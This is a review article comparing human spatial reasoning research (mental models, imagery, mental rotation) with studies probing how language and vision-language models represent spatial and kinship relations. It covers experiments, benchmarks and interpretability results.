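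The same argument applies to the model theory. If people who build models could leave out the cup, the ambiguous problem would need only one layout, with the plate and knife to the left of the jug and fork. It should then be at least as easy as the determinate problem, and Byrne and Johnson-Laird's result would refute their own theory. The result shows that people notice the ambiguity, whether they represent it with two layouts or with an "or". Van der Henst did not claim that people use rules, and he acknowledged that hardly any psychologist still defended a rule theory of spatial reasoning.

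### Johnson-Laird's replies

Johnson-Laird conceded in 1988 that somebody might devise a rule theory to fit his results, since a system of rules can in principle carry out any computation. But he objected that nobody had produced a feasible one, whereas the theory of mental models was simple enough that it could be refuted. Van der Henst's rules partly answer this objection, but they cover only one family of problems and were devised after the results were known.

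The 1988 paper also has evidence that Van der Henst's derivations don't address. Eleven adults drew conclusions from pairs of sentences such as "None of the artists is related to any of the beekeepers" and "All of the beekeepers are related to all of the chemists". These fit one model, and participants were right on 77% of such problems. Changing "all of the chemists" to "some of the chemists" allows several models, and accuracy on those problems was 23%. The word "some" doesn't explain the drop, because participants got 67% of one-model problems containing it right. The formal proofs for the two kinds of problem have the same number of steps and use nearly the same rules, so rule theorists would have to explain the difference by something other than proof length.

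In *Against logical form*, Johnson-Laird challenges the rules themselves. If Philip is to the right of James and James is to the right of Thomas, then Philip is to the right of Thomas, provided that they are sitting along one side of a table. At a small round table, Philip may be opposite Thomas. At a slightly larger one, the inference might work for three people but not four. Van der Henst's rule 5 has the same limitation. Johnson-Laird argues that a rule theory would need an endless supply of such rules, one for each seating arrangement, while a person with a model of the table needs only the meaning of "to the right of". His argument rests on economy rather than experimental evidence, and his own theory still has to explain how people build a model of the right table.

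Experiments support Johnson-Laird's argument about blood relatives. When told that Ann is a blood relative of Beth and Beth is a blood relative of Chris, many people conclude that Ann is a blood relative of Chris. But Ann and Chris might be Beth's mother and father. Geoffrey Goodwin and Johnson-Laird found in 2008 that people made this mistake less often after a reminder that families include relatives by marriage. If people had a rule that allows the inference, the reminder should not stop them, and if they had no such rule, it is unclear why they drew the conclusion at all. On Johnson-Laird's account, they first think of a typical family, such as three siblings, and the reminder helps them think of another.

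### Competing for spatial or verbal memory

Errors alone could not show whether people reason with models, rules or images, so psychologists also tried to find out what form the information takes in memory. One method is to give people a second task while they reason, which should slow the reasoning if both tasks need the same part of working memory. Tapping out a pattern, for example, occupies memory for spatial information, while repeating a word aloud occupies memory for speech.

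André Vandierendonck and Gino De Vooght used this method in 1997 with descriptions of spatial and temporal relations. As Van der Henst reports, people took longer to read the sentences when the second task interfered with visual and spatial processing, but not when it interfered with verbal processing. This suggests that people convert the sentences into a spatial form as they read, even when the sentences describe the order of events.

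Van der Henst thinks such findings are more promising support for mental models than the comparison of error rates. They count against the idea that people store a list of sentences and apply rules to it. But slower reading does not show what people do with the layout afterwards, or whether they look for a second one. He notes that a strict critic would still want problems for which the two theories predict different results, based on the steps each requires. Such problems are hard to find, because a problem that requires more models usually requires more rule steps too.

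### When mental pictures slow reasoning

A mental representation can be spatial without being a picture. Knauff and Johnson-Laird (2003), in *Reasoning and the Visual-Impedance Hypothesis*, summarize experiments, first published in 2002, that distinguish the two. Students first rated how easily various relations brought to mind a picture or a spatial layout. Then 24 participants each judged 32 inferences, such as "The dog is cleaner than the cat, and the ape is dirtier than the cat, so the dog is cleaner than the ape."

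| Type of relation | Examples | Easy to picture | Easy to lay out in space | Mean time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | further north, ancestor of | no | yes | 3.5 s |
| Visuo-spatial | above, in front of | yes | yes | 3.7 s |
| Control | smarter, better | no | no | 3.8 s |
| Visual | cleaner, fatter | yes | no | 4.5 s |

Only the visual relations differed reliably from the rest, making people slower but not less accurate. People were also slower with visual relations in an earlier experiment that used a different form of inference, taking 3.4 seconds, compared with 2.6 for control relations and 2.5 for visuo-spatial ones. Knauff and Johnson-Laird's explanation is that picturing a dirty cat fills working memory with details irrelevant to the answer, which depends only on the order of the three animals.

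These results are hard to explain if people reason by inspecting mental pictures, because the easiest relations to picture should then have been the easiest to reason about. They are less useful for deciding between models and rules. A supporter of rules could say that people treated all the relations as symbols and that the pictures distracted them. Knauff and Johnson-Laird had also expected people to reason faster with spatial relations than with control relations, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

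They then scanned the brains of twelve men who heard the same problems through headphones. Compared with rest, all four types of relation produced activity in parts of the parietal cortex that help represent space. Compared with control relations, only the visual ones produced extra activity in the visual association cortex. This supports the idea that people pictured the dirty cat. The parietal activity fits the theory of mental models, but a comparison with rest doesn't show what that region contributed to the inference.

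If mental images cause the slowdown, people who can't form them should not show it. Damien Le Clézio, Maël Delem and colleagues tested this in *The impact of mental images on reasoning* (2026) with people who have aphantasia, meaning little or no visual imagery. According to the Aphantasia Network's *Do Mental Pictures Slow Reasoning Down?* (2026), the 57 participants with typical imagery took about 2.4 seconds longer on puzzles with easily pictured words. The 47 with aphantasia took about 1.7 seconds longer, but the paper calls the evidence for a slowdown in this group inconclusive. The researchers' conference abstract, *Is Aphantasia Characterized By a Different Cognitive Style That Shapes Reasoning?*, states without qualification that the effect was smaller in aphantasia. The slowdown has therefore held up in people with typical imagery, but its cause is still uncertain.

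### Pictures and models of the same directions

Pictures may matter more when their details are relevant. Sima and colleagues tested this with compass directions. Suppose that A is north of B, and B is south-west of C. The direction of C from A depends on the distances. If A and C are about equally far from B, C is south-east of A. If C is somewhat further from B than A is, C is due east of A.

Some of the students only had to solve the problems, while others also had to imagine the letters as cities, marked by small red squares on a map. All of them faced a blank wall and wore an eye tracker, which they thought measured their pupils. During the first sentence, 9 of the 23 students in the map group moved their eyes along the described direction more often than chance would predict, compared with 2 of 25 in the other group.

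The answers differed too. On problems like the one above, students without the map instruction chose the equal-distance answer 63% of the time and the due-compass answer 23%. The thirteen students in the map group who moved their eyes along the described directions at some stage chose the equal-distance answer 38% of the time and the due-compass answer 55%.

The group without the map instruction made few eye movements, which supports Johnson-Laird's claim that a spatial model is not tied to vision. But the difference between the groups' answers is hard to reconcile with his theory or with Stephen Kosslyn's theory of mental imagery. Both theories hold that a mental picture gets its layout from an underlying spatial representation, so both groups should have preferred the same layout. Sima and colleagues suggest that people may adjust the distances when they turn a model into a picture, or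 process the same distances differently.

The evidence for this difference is modest because it depends on thirteen people whom the researchers selected by their eye movements, and the mention of a map may have changed how they understood the task. These students were no slower than those without the map instruction. That fits Knauff and Johnson-Laird's hypothesis because the hypothesis concerns only pictures whose details are irrelevant, and this picture contained the directions people needed.

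### Route and survey descriptions

A picture shows a scene from one viewpoint, but a spatial model does not have to. In *Spatial Mental Models Derived from Survey and Route Descriptions*, Taylor and Tversky (1992) tested whether readers' models keep the viewpoint of the text. They invented a resort area, a small town, a zoo and a convention center, each with 11 to 15 landmarks, and wrote two descriptions of each place. The route description leads "you" past landmarks on your left and right, while the survey description gives positions from above using north, south, east and west.

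After reading a description, students judged statements about the place and drew a map from memory. Some statements came directly from one of the texts. Others required an inference, either from a route perspective (driving from the town hall to the gas station, you pass Maple Street on your right) or from a survey perspective (the gas station is east of the river and south of Maple Street). Tversky explains in *Spatial Mental Models* (1991) that readers whose models kept the viewpoint of the text should do better on inferences from that viewpoint.

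In Taylor and Tversky's first experiment, with 30 students, those who had read a route description were as fast and accurate on survey inferences as on route inferences, and so were those who had read a survey description. The test could detect differences, because students were faster and more accurate on statements they had read. Taylor and Tversky concluded that readers remember something close to the wording of the text and also build a model of the place. They compare it to an architect's model of a town, which a person can look at from any side but cannot see from all sides at once.

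Three further experiments gave much the same result. In one, 14 students studied maps instead of texts and answered questions from the two perspectives equally quickly. In the last, 68 students read a single description without knowing they would have to draw a map, so they had less reason to prepare for a change of perspective.

There were two exceptions. In the second experiment, route readers made more errors than survey readers on route inferences. In the third, however, route readers answered route inferences faster than survey readers, but not more accurately. Neither pattern appeared in the other experiments.

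The study is also indirect evidence about whether people reason with rules. Tversky notes that readers could answer the inference questions by applying spatial rules to the remembered text. She sets this possibility aside because of Byrne and Johnson-Laird's results, but Van der Henst later showed that those results can't exclude it. A better reason to doubt it is that a reader who had stored only "on your left" and "on your right" would need extra steps to answer in compass directions, and so should be slower. The times were equal, though rules could still explain this if readers worked out the compass directions while reading.

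Readers may retain some of the viewpoint in other ways. Students drew landmarks in roughly the order the text introduced them. In the first three experiments, they also took longer to study route descriptions, perhaps because they had to keep track of a moving observer. Taylor and Tversky accept that people represent a perspective while reading, and suggest that readers combine a series of partial views into a more abstract model. But Sima and colleagues later found that a slight change in the instructions can change the kind of representation people use.

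Taylor and Tversky limit their conclusion to clear texts that fix every location, and to broad relations such as "left of" and "north of". Walter Perrig and Walter Kintsch had found in 1985 that women, but not men, kept the perspective of a text. That effect appeared in only one of their two studies, though, and readers made so many errors that they may not have formed complete models. People who learn a real place by walking through it are better at judging route distances, while those who learn it from a map are better at judging straight-line distances. A description gives little information about either kind of distance, so a reader's model may be free of viewpoint partly because it contains so little detail.

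### Supported and disputed claims

The most recent statement of the theory, by Khemlani, Bio and Trafton in 2026, allows symbols alongside the iconic parts of a model. *Against logical form* mentions a similar idea from Vandierendonck's group, in which people mark an uncertain position with a symbol instead of building a second layout. Allowing symbols brings the theory closer to its rival, because a layout with a note that the plate could be on either side of the cup contains much the same information as Van der Henst's "or" statement.

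The best-supported claim is that people often combine the sentences of a clear description into one spatial representation. Evidence for it comes from memory for layouts, interference from spatial tasks and the ease of switching between route and survey perspectives. Good evidence also suggests that this representation need not be a picture. *Spatial reasoning*, on the theory's website, makes the broader claim that such layouts are "at the heart of human thought", even in thought about non-spatial relations. The experiments with "smarter" and "better" give this broader claim little support, because people reasoned about those relations just as quickly without an obvious layout.

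People probably don't all reason in the same way. Bacon, Handley and McDonald (2007), in *Reasoning and dyslexia*, cite earlier studies in which most people seemed to use either a verbal or a spatial strategy. If so, a group's average results could fit the theory of mental models even if some members reasoned with words.

Psychologists also disagree about whether the number of models determines how hard a problem is. In *Going Round in Circles*, a 2024 study of geometric reasoning, participants found inferences with two possible models harder than those with three or four, contrary to the prediction of mental model theory. The number of changes needed to reach a counterexample, which predicts many of the errors in problems about rows of objects, did not explain the results either. Rule theories could explain them only by adding an ad hoc assumption.

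## How language models represent relations described in text

A language model could combine the spatial relations in a description into one layout as it processes the text, as people often do, or it could store them separately and connect them only when a question requires it. Researchers can study this more directly in models than in people, because they can copy a model's internal states, alter them and see how its answers change.

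In October 2026, Qin and colleagues did this with 11 open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters. The models mostly stored each stated relation as a separate link and joined the links after the question arrived.

Each prompt contained two statements about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol." The model was asked about a relation that neither statement gave, such as whether Carol's grandmother is Alice, and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. The 14 settings covered family relations, orderings such as age and height, genes that activate or repress each other, and equality. Three were spatial, but only along a single line (east and west, north and south, or ahead and behind).

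Models with more than about ten billion parameters answered reliably in most settings. They did so even when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names, so they weren't relying on what they had learned about particular names.

### Separating names from roles

Qin and colleagues recorded a model's vectors for the two statements, at every layer, as a grid with one row per token. Anything the model later uses from the statements has to come from this grid. The researchers then combined rows from different prompts into what they call a mosaic:

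1. They ran the model on a control prompt, "Alice has daughter Beth. Beth has daughter Carol", and recorded the grid.
2. They did the same with a donor prompt, "Daisy has daughter Eve. Eve has daughter Fiona."
3. In the control grid, they replaced the row for the first "Beth" with the donor's row for the first "Eve".
4. They held this mosaic fixed, asked the model a question, and compared its answer probabilities with those for the original grid.

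They repeated each experiment 50 times with new names, for every combination of model and setting.

The swap distinguishes two ways the model might store the first statement. If the model attaches "has mother Alice" to Beth, then moving Eve's row would also move "has mother Daisy". If it stores the names separately from the roles they fill in the family tree, Eve would take over Beth's role and become Alice's daughter.

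The models answered that Eve's mother was Alice and her daughter was Carol, although Eve had replaced Beth only in the first statement. They had evidently represented the daughter in the first statement and the mother in the second as the same person. To that extent, they had combined the two statements before receiving the question.

The models might instead have stored the order of the words and worked out the family relations later. To test this, the researchers swapped the position information for Alice and Beth in two ways. A model that relied on word order should then have answered that Alice was Beth's daughter, but the answers hardly changed.

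Names and roles also combine in a simple way. The row for a name is approximately the sum of a vector for the name and a vector for its role:

row(name, role) ≈ name vector + role vector

If Daisy comes first in one family and last in another, subtracting her row in one family from her row in the other cancels the name and leaves the difference between the two roles. Qin and colleagues added this difference to Alice's row and subtracted it from Carol's. The model then answered as if Alice and Carol had swapped places.

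This experiment gave unexpected results in some of the ordering settings. The examples the researchers cite appear to be the three spatial settings. They suspect that later tokens still held copies of the original information after the change. The evidence for a simple sum is therefore weaker for "east of" than for "has daughter".

### Joining the links after the question

Another mosaic tested when the model infers a relation that neither of the prompt's two statements gives directly. In the control prompt, Alice has a daughter, Beth, and Beth has a daughter, Carol, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. The donor prompt has the same second statement, but Beth is Alice's mother, so Carol is Alice's sister.

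In the control grid, the researchers replaced the rows from the second "has daughter" to "Carol" with those from the donor. If the model computes Carol's place in the whole family while processing the text, this replacement should make her Alice's sister. If the rows contain only her link to Beth, she should remain Alice's granddaughter.

To identify the granddaughter, the language models had to follow the links from Alice to Beth and from Beth to Carol when the question came. PRISM instead fixes each object's position relative to all the earlier ones as soon as a sentence mentions it. In the debate over whether people reason with models or rules, the language models' method is closer to applying a rule to stored propositions than to inspecting a layout. Qin and colleagues compare it to a classical symbol-processing system.

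There were exceptions, mostly in family trees. When the researchers exchanged the control and donor prompts, Gemma 3 27B answered some questions about the same mosaic according to the donor's family and others according to the control's. It also had trouble with the relation between Beth and Carol, which was identical in both prompts. This would make sense if Carol's position came from one family tree and Beth's from the other. Llama 3.1 70B was a similar exception, because its internal states at the second "daughter" depended on both statements, although those at "Carol" depended mainly on the second. The models therefore sometimes combine the statements during reading, but the researchers don't know why they do so for some questions and not others.

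The test is also harder to interpret for spatial relations. Reversing the first link in the family tree produces another definite answer, "sister". But if a library is east of a museum and the museum is east of a station, reversing the first link puts the library west of the museum and leaves its position relative to the station unknown. Qin and colleagues found that models don't reliably answer "Unknown" in such cases. The clearest evidence that models join links late, and the clearest exceptions, therefore come from kinship.

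The result may not hold for models that reason in writing before they answer. Qin and colleagues point out that such a model could reorganise its representation as it writes. It might, for instance, list the three buildings in order and then use that list to answer.

### A false memory that fits no family tree

To answer "Who is Beth's mother?", a model of this kind has to find Beth's role from her name, move to her mother's role, and find the name assigned to that role. Qin and colleagues showed that the model uses different entries in its memory to look up a role than to look up a name. Each entry has a key, which determines when the model retrieves it, and a value, which is the information it retrieves. In Gemma 3 27B, they could remove name information from about 99% of the keys and values before performance on family trees declined significantly.

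They then edited only the entries that supply the name for Alice's role, replacing Alice with Daisy. After the edit, the model answered that Beth's mother was Daisy but still answered that Alice's daughter was Beth, which cannot both be true in the same family tree.

According to the theory of mental models, a single model can't contain such a contradiction. The fork's position relative to the scissors and the scissors' position relative to the fork both depend on where the two objects are, so moving the fork changes both relations. In the language model, a relation and its converse depended partly on different entries, so the researchers could change one without changing the other.

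The contradiction was in the names, however, not the family structure. The edit is like changing the name card on a chair without updating the guest list. Looking up Alice on the list still leads to the right chair, but the card there reads "Daisy". The researchers also created the contradiction with their edit, so it doesn't show that models contradict themselves in normal use. When they edited keys instead and asked yes-or-no questions, the model accepted both that Daisy was Beth's mother and that Beth was Daisy's daughter. Some edits in the ordering settings had unexpected effects, perhaps because other entries held copies of the information.

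### Spatial directions inside small models

Other researchers have looked for spatial information with probes, which are simple formulas trained to predict properties such as an object's position from a network's internal states. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) probed a Llama 3.2 model with three billion parameters as it processed sentences such as "The cup is above the table", which covered 61 objects and six relations. The probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but this is an easy test because each sentence states the relation.

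If a language model's internal states represent relations as directions that fit together as they do in space, "above" should be the opposite of "below" and at right angles to "left", and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and right". Tehenan and colleagues found roughly this pattern after reducing the internal states to three dimensions. In a late layer, such sums were on average only 6 degrees away from the directions for the diagonal relations.

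However, the tidy geometry describes only a small part of the network's activity. In the full internal states, the average difference was 67 degrees. The directions for "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees from being opposites, so they were almost unrelated.

To test whether the model used these directions, the researchers added one of them to its internal states and asked where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 cases. It always matched for "above", "below" and "left", but only 5% of the time for "behind". The directions clearly affect what the model writes, but adding the "above" direction might just make the word "above" more likely, without changing where the model represents the object. It would be more informative to move one object and check whether its unstated relations to other objects changed too.

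In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models problems that required inference. The models had to find the relation between two objects from a chain of statements, track a heading through a series of turns, and calculate a final position after a series of movements and other transformations. They answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. The table gives results in English for two models with seven and eight billion parameters. The probe score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

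| Task | Qwen2.5 accuracy | Qwen2.5 probe score | Llama 3 accuracy | Llama 3 probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 49% | 0.37 | 4% | 0.38 |
| Heading | 28% | about 0 | 2% | about 0 |
| Final position | 62% | 0.40 | 2% | 0.39 |

The probes found as much spatial information in Llama 3 as in Qwen2.5, although Llama 3 almost never answered correctly. Its accuracy was so far below chance that it may have failed to answer in the required format. Accuracy alone would not have revealed the information inside the network, nor would the probe scores alone have revealed the difference in performance between the two models.

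An and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5 uses some of this information. In the task about final positions, they replaced internal states in the middle layers with states from a different path, and the answers shifted towards that path. The same change in the last layers had little effect. They then separated the internal states into features and found that only 12 to 18% of the spatial features overlapped between tasks. This is evidence against the model using a single map for every spatial problem, at least in a network of this size.

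Removing the main spatial features reduced accuracy on the heading task by 29%, which is hard to explain because Qwen2.5 was already near chance on that task and the probes had found no information about headings.

### Descriptions that leave the answer open

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about the Region Connection Calculus?*, tested whether language models prefer the same layouts as people when a description fits several. The calculus they used, RCC-8, has eight relations between regions, and exactly one holds between any two. The regions can be disconnected, touch only at the boundary, partly overlap or coincide. The other four relations have one region inside the other, either touching its boundary or not, and either region can be the inner one.

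Combining two relations may leave one possibility or many for a third. If a pond lies well inside a park, and the park is disconnected from a wood, the pond is disconnected from the wood. But if a picnic area and a patch of shade both lie well inside the park, any of the eight relations could hold between them.

Cohn and Blackwell first asked six models to list every possible relation for 49 combinations, 30 times each. They scored each list by dividing the number of relations it shared with the correct list by the number that appeared in either list. A model that named two of four correct relations and one wrong one would score 2/5, or 0.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with 0.69, and its list was completely correct 35% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.33, barely above the 0.31 expected from guessing.

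The researchers then replaced the relation names with invented words such as "narkil" but kept the definitions. Claude's score fell to 0.58 and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 0.25. Qin and colleagues' models had handled invented names for people and places well, but here the invented words stood for the relations, so the models could draw less easily on what they had learned about RCC-8 in training.

For 37 of the 49 combinations, more than one relation is possible. In 2007, Marco Ragni and colleagues had asked 20 German speakers and 20 Mongolian speakers which relation they preferred in these cases, without letting them draw. Between 30% and 87.5% of people chose the most popular answer, depending on the combination. Both groups preferred "disconnected" whenever it was possible. Cohn and Blackwell put the same questions to the language models:

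| Model | Agreed with people's preferred relation | Chose an impossible relation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 of 37 | 2 of 37 |
| GPT-4o | 19 of 37 | 6 of 37 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 of 37 | 17 of 37 |

Random choice would agree with people about 13% of the time, but this is a weak comparison. "Disconnected" is possible for 23 of the 37 combinations, so a program that always gave that answer would agree with people about as often as Claude did. GPT-3.5 Turbo's results look rather like that program's. Nearly half the model's answers were impossible, but 18 of the other 20 agreed with people's preference. Agreement alone doesn't show that a model builds one layout first, as people seem to. The models also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

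*SpatialText* gives language models a test close to Byrne and Johnson-Laird's comparison of determinate and ambiguous descriptions. Some of its computer-generated descriptions fix the whole arrangement, while others leave out links so that certain relations cannot be determined. The researchers conclude that models often do worse with complete information, which they call the "Paradox of Omniscience".

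One study tested seven language models with up to 12 billion parameters on complete and incomplete descriptions of two- and three-dimensional scenes, with mixed results. Across the 14 combinations of model and scene type, overall accuracy was lower with incomplete descriptions in eight and higher in six. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions was lower in 13. For example, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on these questions about three-dimensional scenes fell from 93% to 68%. On questions that asked for the relation between two objects, accuracy was usually higher with incomplete descriptions.

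The comparison also can't show whether models have the difficulties that Byrne and Johnson-Laird found in people. It doesn't separate cases where all the possible layouts give the same answer from cases where the answer depends on the layout. The incomplete descriptions also leave out links, so the models have less information to combine as well as more layouts to consider.

Even when the layout is fixed, a phrase such as "in front of the car" can be ambiguous because its meaning depends on the frame of reference. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) tested which frame of reference vision-language models prefer. Most preferred the viewer's, as English speakers usually do. GPT-4o clearly preferred it for left and right, but hardly at all for front and back.

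### Changes of viewpoint in text

*SpatialText* also has 485 questions about people's written descriptions of real rooms. The paper identifies changes of viewpoint as the models' main weakness. In one example, a person lies on their back with their head to the north. Their left side is to the east, but models tend to answer "west", perhaps because west is on the left of most maps.

The scores don't support such a general conclusion. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, correctly answered 86% of the questions about changes of viewpoint and 75% of those about fixed relations between objects. Gemma 2 9B also did better on changes of viewpoint, with 60% against 52%.

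*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* reports contrary evidence from MentalMap, a benchmark of questions about 100 computer-generated homes. The questions have six levels, ranging from stated facts about an object to changes of viewpoint, the effects of events, and a written graph of the scene. The researchers tested 13 models in eight languages, with more than 47,000 items per model. Whenever a model scored above 40% on stated facts in a language, its score on changes of viewpoint in that language was less than half as high. Across the languages, GPT-4o averaged 29% on changes of viewpoint, 40% on the effects of events, and 74% on the graphs.

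The graphs mainly record which object is in or on another, so a correct graph need not contain the directions needed for a change of viewpoint. GPT-4o's high score for graphs therefore doesn't mean that it had a full layout. The models were better at listing objects than at giving the relations between them. In English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 87 out of 100 for the objects in its graphs and 53 for the relations.

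Asking for step-by-step reasoning affected models very differently. On changes of viewpoint in English, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 points. The gain fits Qin and colleagues' suggestion that a model can reorganise information as it writes, although MentalMap doesn't test this by examining the models' internal workings.

Some of the scores may reflect problems with the test. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 90% of yes-or-no questions about rotation in English, but only 0 to 3% in most other languages, far below chance. The model may have repeated the same wrong answer in those languages, or the scoring may have rejected its wording.

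The researchers also ran a pilot in which at least three native speakers of each language answered a sample of the questions without taking notes. They scored 0% on questions about changes of viewpoint in all eight languages, and averaged 41% on those about the effects of events. The researchers attribute this to the limits of working memory when people only have text to work from. But Taylor and Tversky's readers could answer questions from a new perspective after studying a description, so people don't generally fail at this. The pilot also counted skipped questions as wrong, and all the skipped questions were about changes of viewpoint or sequences of events. A low score on MentalMap's viewpoint questions therefore isn't evidence that a language model lacks an ability that people have.

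## Mental rotation in people and neural networks

In a test of mental rotation, a person imagines an object turned, usually to judge whether two shapes are the same or mirror images. The person's viewpoint stays fixed, whereas in a perspective-taking test they imagine a different one. As well as scoring the answers to rotation tests, psychologists can increase the angle in small steps and measure how much longer people take. Vision-language models have no obvious equivalent of this response time, so researchers have mostly compared the models' accuracy with people's.

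### Shepard and Metzler's experiment

In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) showed eight adults pairs of line drawings and timed how long they took to tell whether the two objects had the same shape. Each object consisted of ten cubes joined face to face, forming an arm with three right-angled bends. In half of the pairs, one object was a rotated copy of the other, and in the rest it was a rotated mirror image. Participants pulled a right-hand lever for "same" and a left-hand lever for "different". Each judged 1,600 pairs over eight to ten one-hour sessions.

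The "different" objects in the mental rotation task were mirror images, which prevented a shortcut. If they had differed by an extra bend, people could have looked for the bend and ignored the orientation. A mirror image has the same parts in the same order, so people had to work out how the parts lay relative to each other in space.

In half of the "same" pairs, the two objects differed by a rotation in the plane of the picture, like a photograph turned on a table. In the other half, they differed by a rotation in depth, around a vertical axis, which changes the drawing because some faces of the cubes come into view and others disappear. The angle between the two objects ranged from 0° to 180° in steps of 20°.

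Participants made mistakes on only 3.2% of trials. For "same" pairs, the time they took to answer correctly rose in a straight line with the angle:

time = a + b × angle

The constant a is the time for two objects at the same orientation, which includes looking at the drawings and pulling the lever. The slope b is the extra time for each degree. For all eight participants, a was about 1 second. At 180°, their individual averages ranged from 4 to 6 seconds.

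For a participant who took 4 seconds at 180°, b is (4 − 1) / 180, or 1/60 of a second per degree, which is a speed of 60° per second. This participant should need 1 + 80/60, or about 2.3 seconds, when the objects are 80° apart. For a participant who took 6 seconds at 180°, b is 5/180, the speed is 36° per second, and an 80° difference should take about 3.2 seconds. Shepard and Metzler put the average speed at roughly 60° per second, although by these rounded times only the fastest participants would have reached that speed.

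When the researchers analyzed each participant and each kind of turn separately, the times rose in a straight line in all 16 cases, with no significant curvature. Turns in depth took no longer than turns in the picture plane. If people had compared the drawings as flat patterns, turns in depth should have been harder.

"Different" pairs took 3.8 seconds on average, nearly a second longer than "same" pairs. No rotation aligns an object with its mirror image, so the times for "different" pairs can't be plotted against angle of rotation. Participants typically said they had mentally turned one end of an object to match the corresponding end of the other, then noticed that the free ends pointed in different directions.

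### Explanations of the straight line

A physical object that turns at a steady speed takes twice as long to turn twice as far. If people imagine one object turning at a steady speed until it matches the other, their response times should follow the same rule. If they turn a three-dimensional representation of the object rather than a copy of the drawing, depth should make no difference. All eight participants said they had done the task this way and couldn't turn the object faster than a certain rate.

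People take longer to compare two objects when the angle between them is larger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, this result seemed to refute the behaviourist doctrine that thought depends entirely on language. Someone comparing verbal descriptions of the objects would have no obvious reason to take longer at larger angles.

Mental rotation is not the only possible explanation for the linear increase in response time with angle. In 1976, Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked people's eyes during a version of the task. They argued that people compare the drawings part by part and have to look back and forth more often when the angle is larger. On this account, the extra time comes from eye movements, and people don't need to rotate anything mentally.

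Shepard and his student Lynn Cooper had already run an experiment that avoids this problem. They showed people one tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or backward. People had no second picture to look back at, but they still took longer the further the letter was from upright. The increase was less regular, however.

Cooper found stronger evidence for gradual turning in another experiment, published in 1976. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (Khazoum, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes how she asked people to imagine a polygon turning at a given speed, then interrupted them with a test shape. People answered quickly when the shape appeared at the orientation the imagined polygon should have reached by then. Otherwise, they took longer the further the shape was from that orientation. We would expect this if the imagined polygon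 passed through intermediate orientations as it turned.

People who have been blind from birth also take longer at larger angles. The representation therefore doesn't have to be visual, which fits Johnson-Laird's distinction between a spatial model and a picture.

### Pylyshyn's objection and Kosslyn's reply

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn accepted the results of such experiments but questioned what they show about the mind. He argued that a regular pattern in people's responses can come from their cognitive architecture (the mind's fixed mechanisms) or from what they know about the things they are imagining. Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, compares this with a box that emits long and short pulses in a regular pattern. The pulses are Morse code for English words, so the pattern comes from English spelling, not from how the box is wired.

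People's knowledge of how things look and move is often tacit: they can use it without being able to state it. If someone takes about a minute to imagine a performance of the *Minute Waltz*, we can infer only that they know how long the piece lasts, not what format their mental images have. Similarly, people know that a real object takes longer to turn further. If they reproduce this timing when they imagine an object turning, their response times will increase linearly with the angle of rotation, whatever form the mental representation takes.

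Pylyshyn's test for tacit knowledge is whether the pattern changes when people understand the task differently. He calls patterns that change this way "cognitively penetrable". His best-known evidence comes from imagined maps, on which people usually take longer to shift their attention to a place further away. This looks like evidence that the image itself has distances. However, the effect of distance disappeared when Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon asked people to imagine a light going off at one place as another came on elsewhere. It also disappeared when people had to give the compass direction from one place to another.

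In 1981, Pylyshyn argued that instructions and the exact form of the task can change the results of mental rotation experiments as well. Pylyshyn (1979) had already questioned how much the comparison with a turning object explains. He pointed out that nobody had proposed that an imagined object must speed up and slow down like a real one. Even if people took longer to turn an object they imagined to be heavy, it would be absurd to conclude that the image was heavy.

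Stephen Kosslyn, the main defender of picture-like mental images, thinks images represent space by being laid out in space. Such an image has to show an object at some orientation, while a verbal description can leave it out. This would explain why people have to turn an image before comparing it with another. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied to Pylyshyn that tacit knowledge is not a complete explanation of the findings on imagery, "if it is an explanation at all". They also argued that knowledge about the brain is crucial to settling the debate, and that it was unclear what alternative theory Pylyshyn was proposing.

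Pylyshyn partly conceded the last point. He called his view that imagery uses the same mechanisms as other reasoning a "null hypothesis", and admitted that he didn't really believe it. He only thought that nobody had yet correctly explained how imagery differs.

Tacit knowledge is a good explanation when experimenters tell people to imagine something moving, as Cooper did with her polygons, but it works less well for Shepard and Metzler's experiment. They asked for a quick and accurate answer and never told anyone to use imagery, so participants who were free to choose their timing would have done better to skip the imagined rotation. Pylyshyn could answer that people imagined a realistic rotation because it seemed the natural way to solve the problem, but that doesn't explain why they couldn't speed it up, if their own reports are right. The straight-line relation between angle and response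 time is therefore fairly good evidence that people go through some process that takes longer for larger angles, but much weaker evidence that the process works on something like a picture.

### Vision-language models and rotated letters

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, gave people and vision-language models a simpler rotation test. The task in each trial was to say whether two letter-like shapes were the same or mirror images, and all rotations were in the picture plane. There were 26 shapes at 36 angles, in steps of 10°, with four versions of each, which makes 3,744 trials.

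Four models released in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen2.5-VL) answered 56.7% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They scored 56.9% when asked to reason in words first. Three models trained specifically for reasoning (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4) averaged 58.1%. People scored 79.6%, well below the 96.8% of Shepard and Metzler's highly practised participants.

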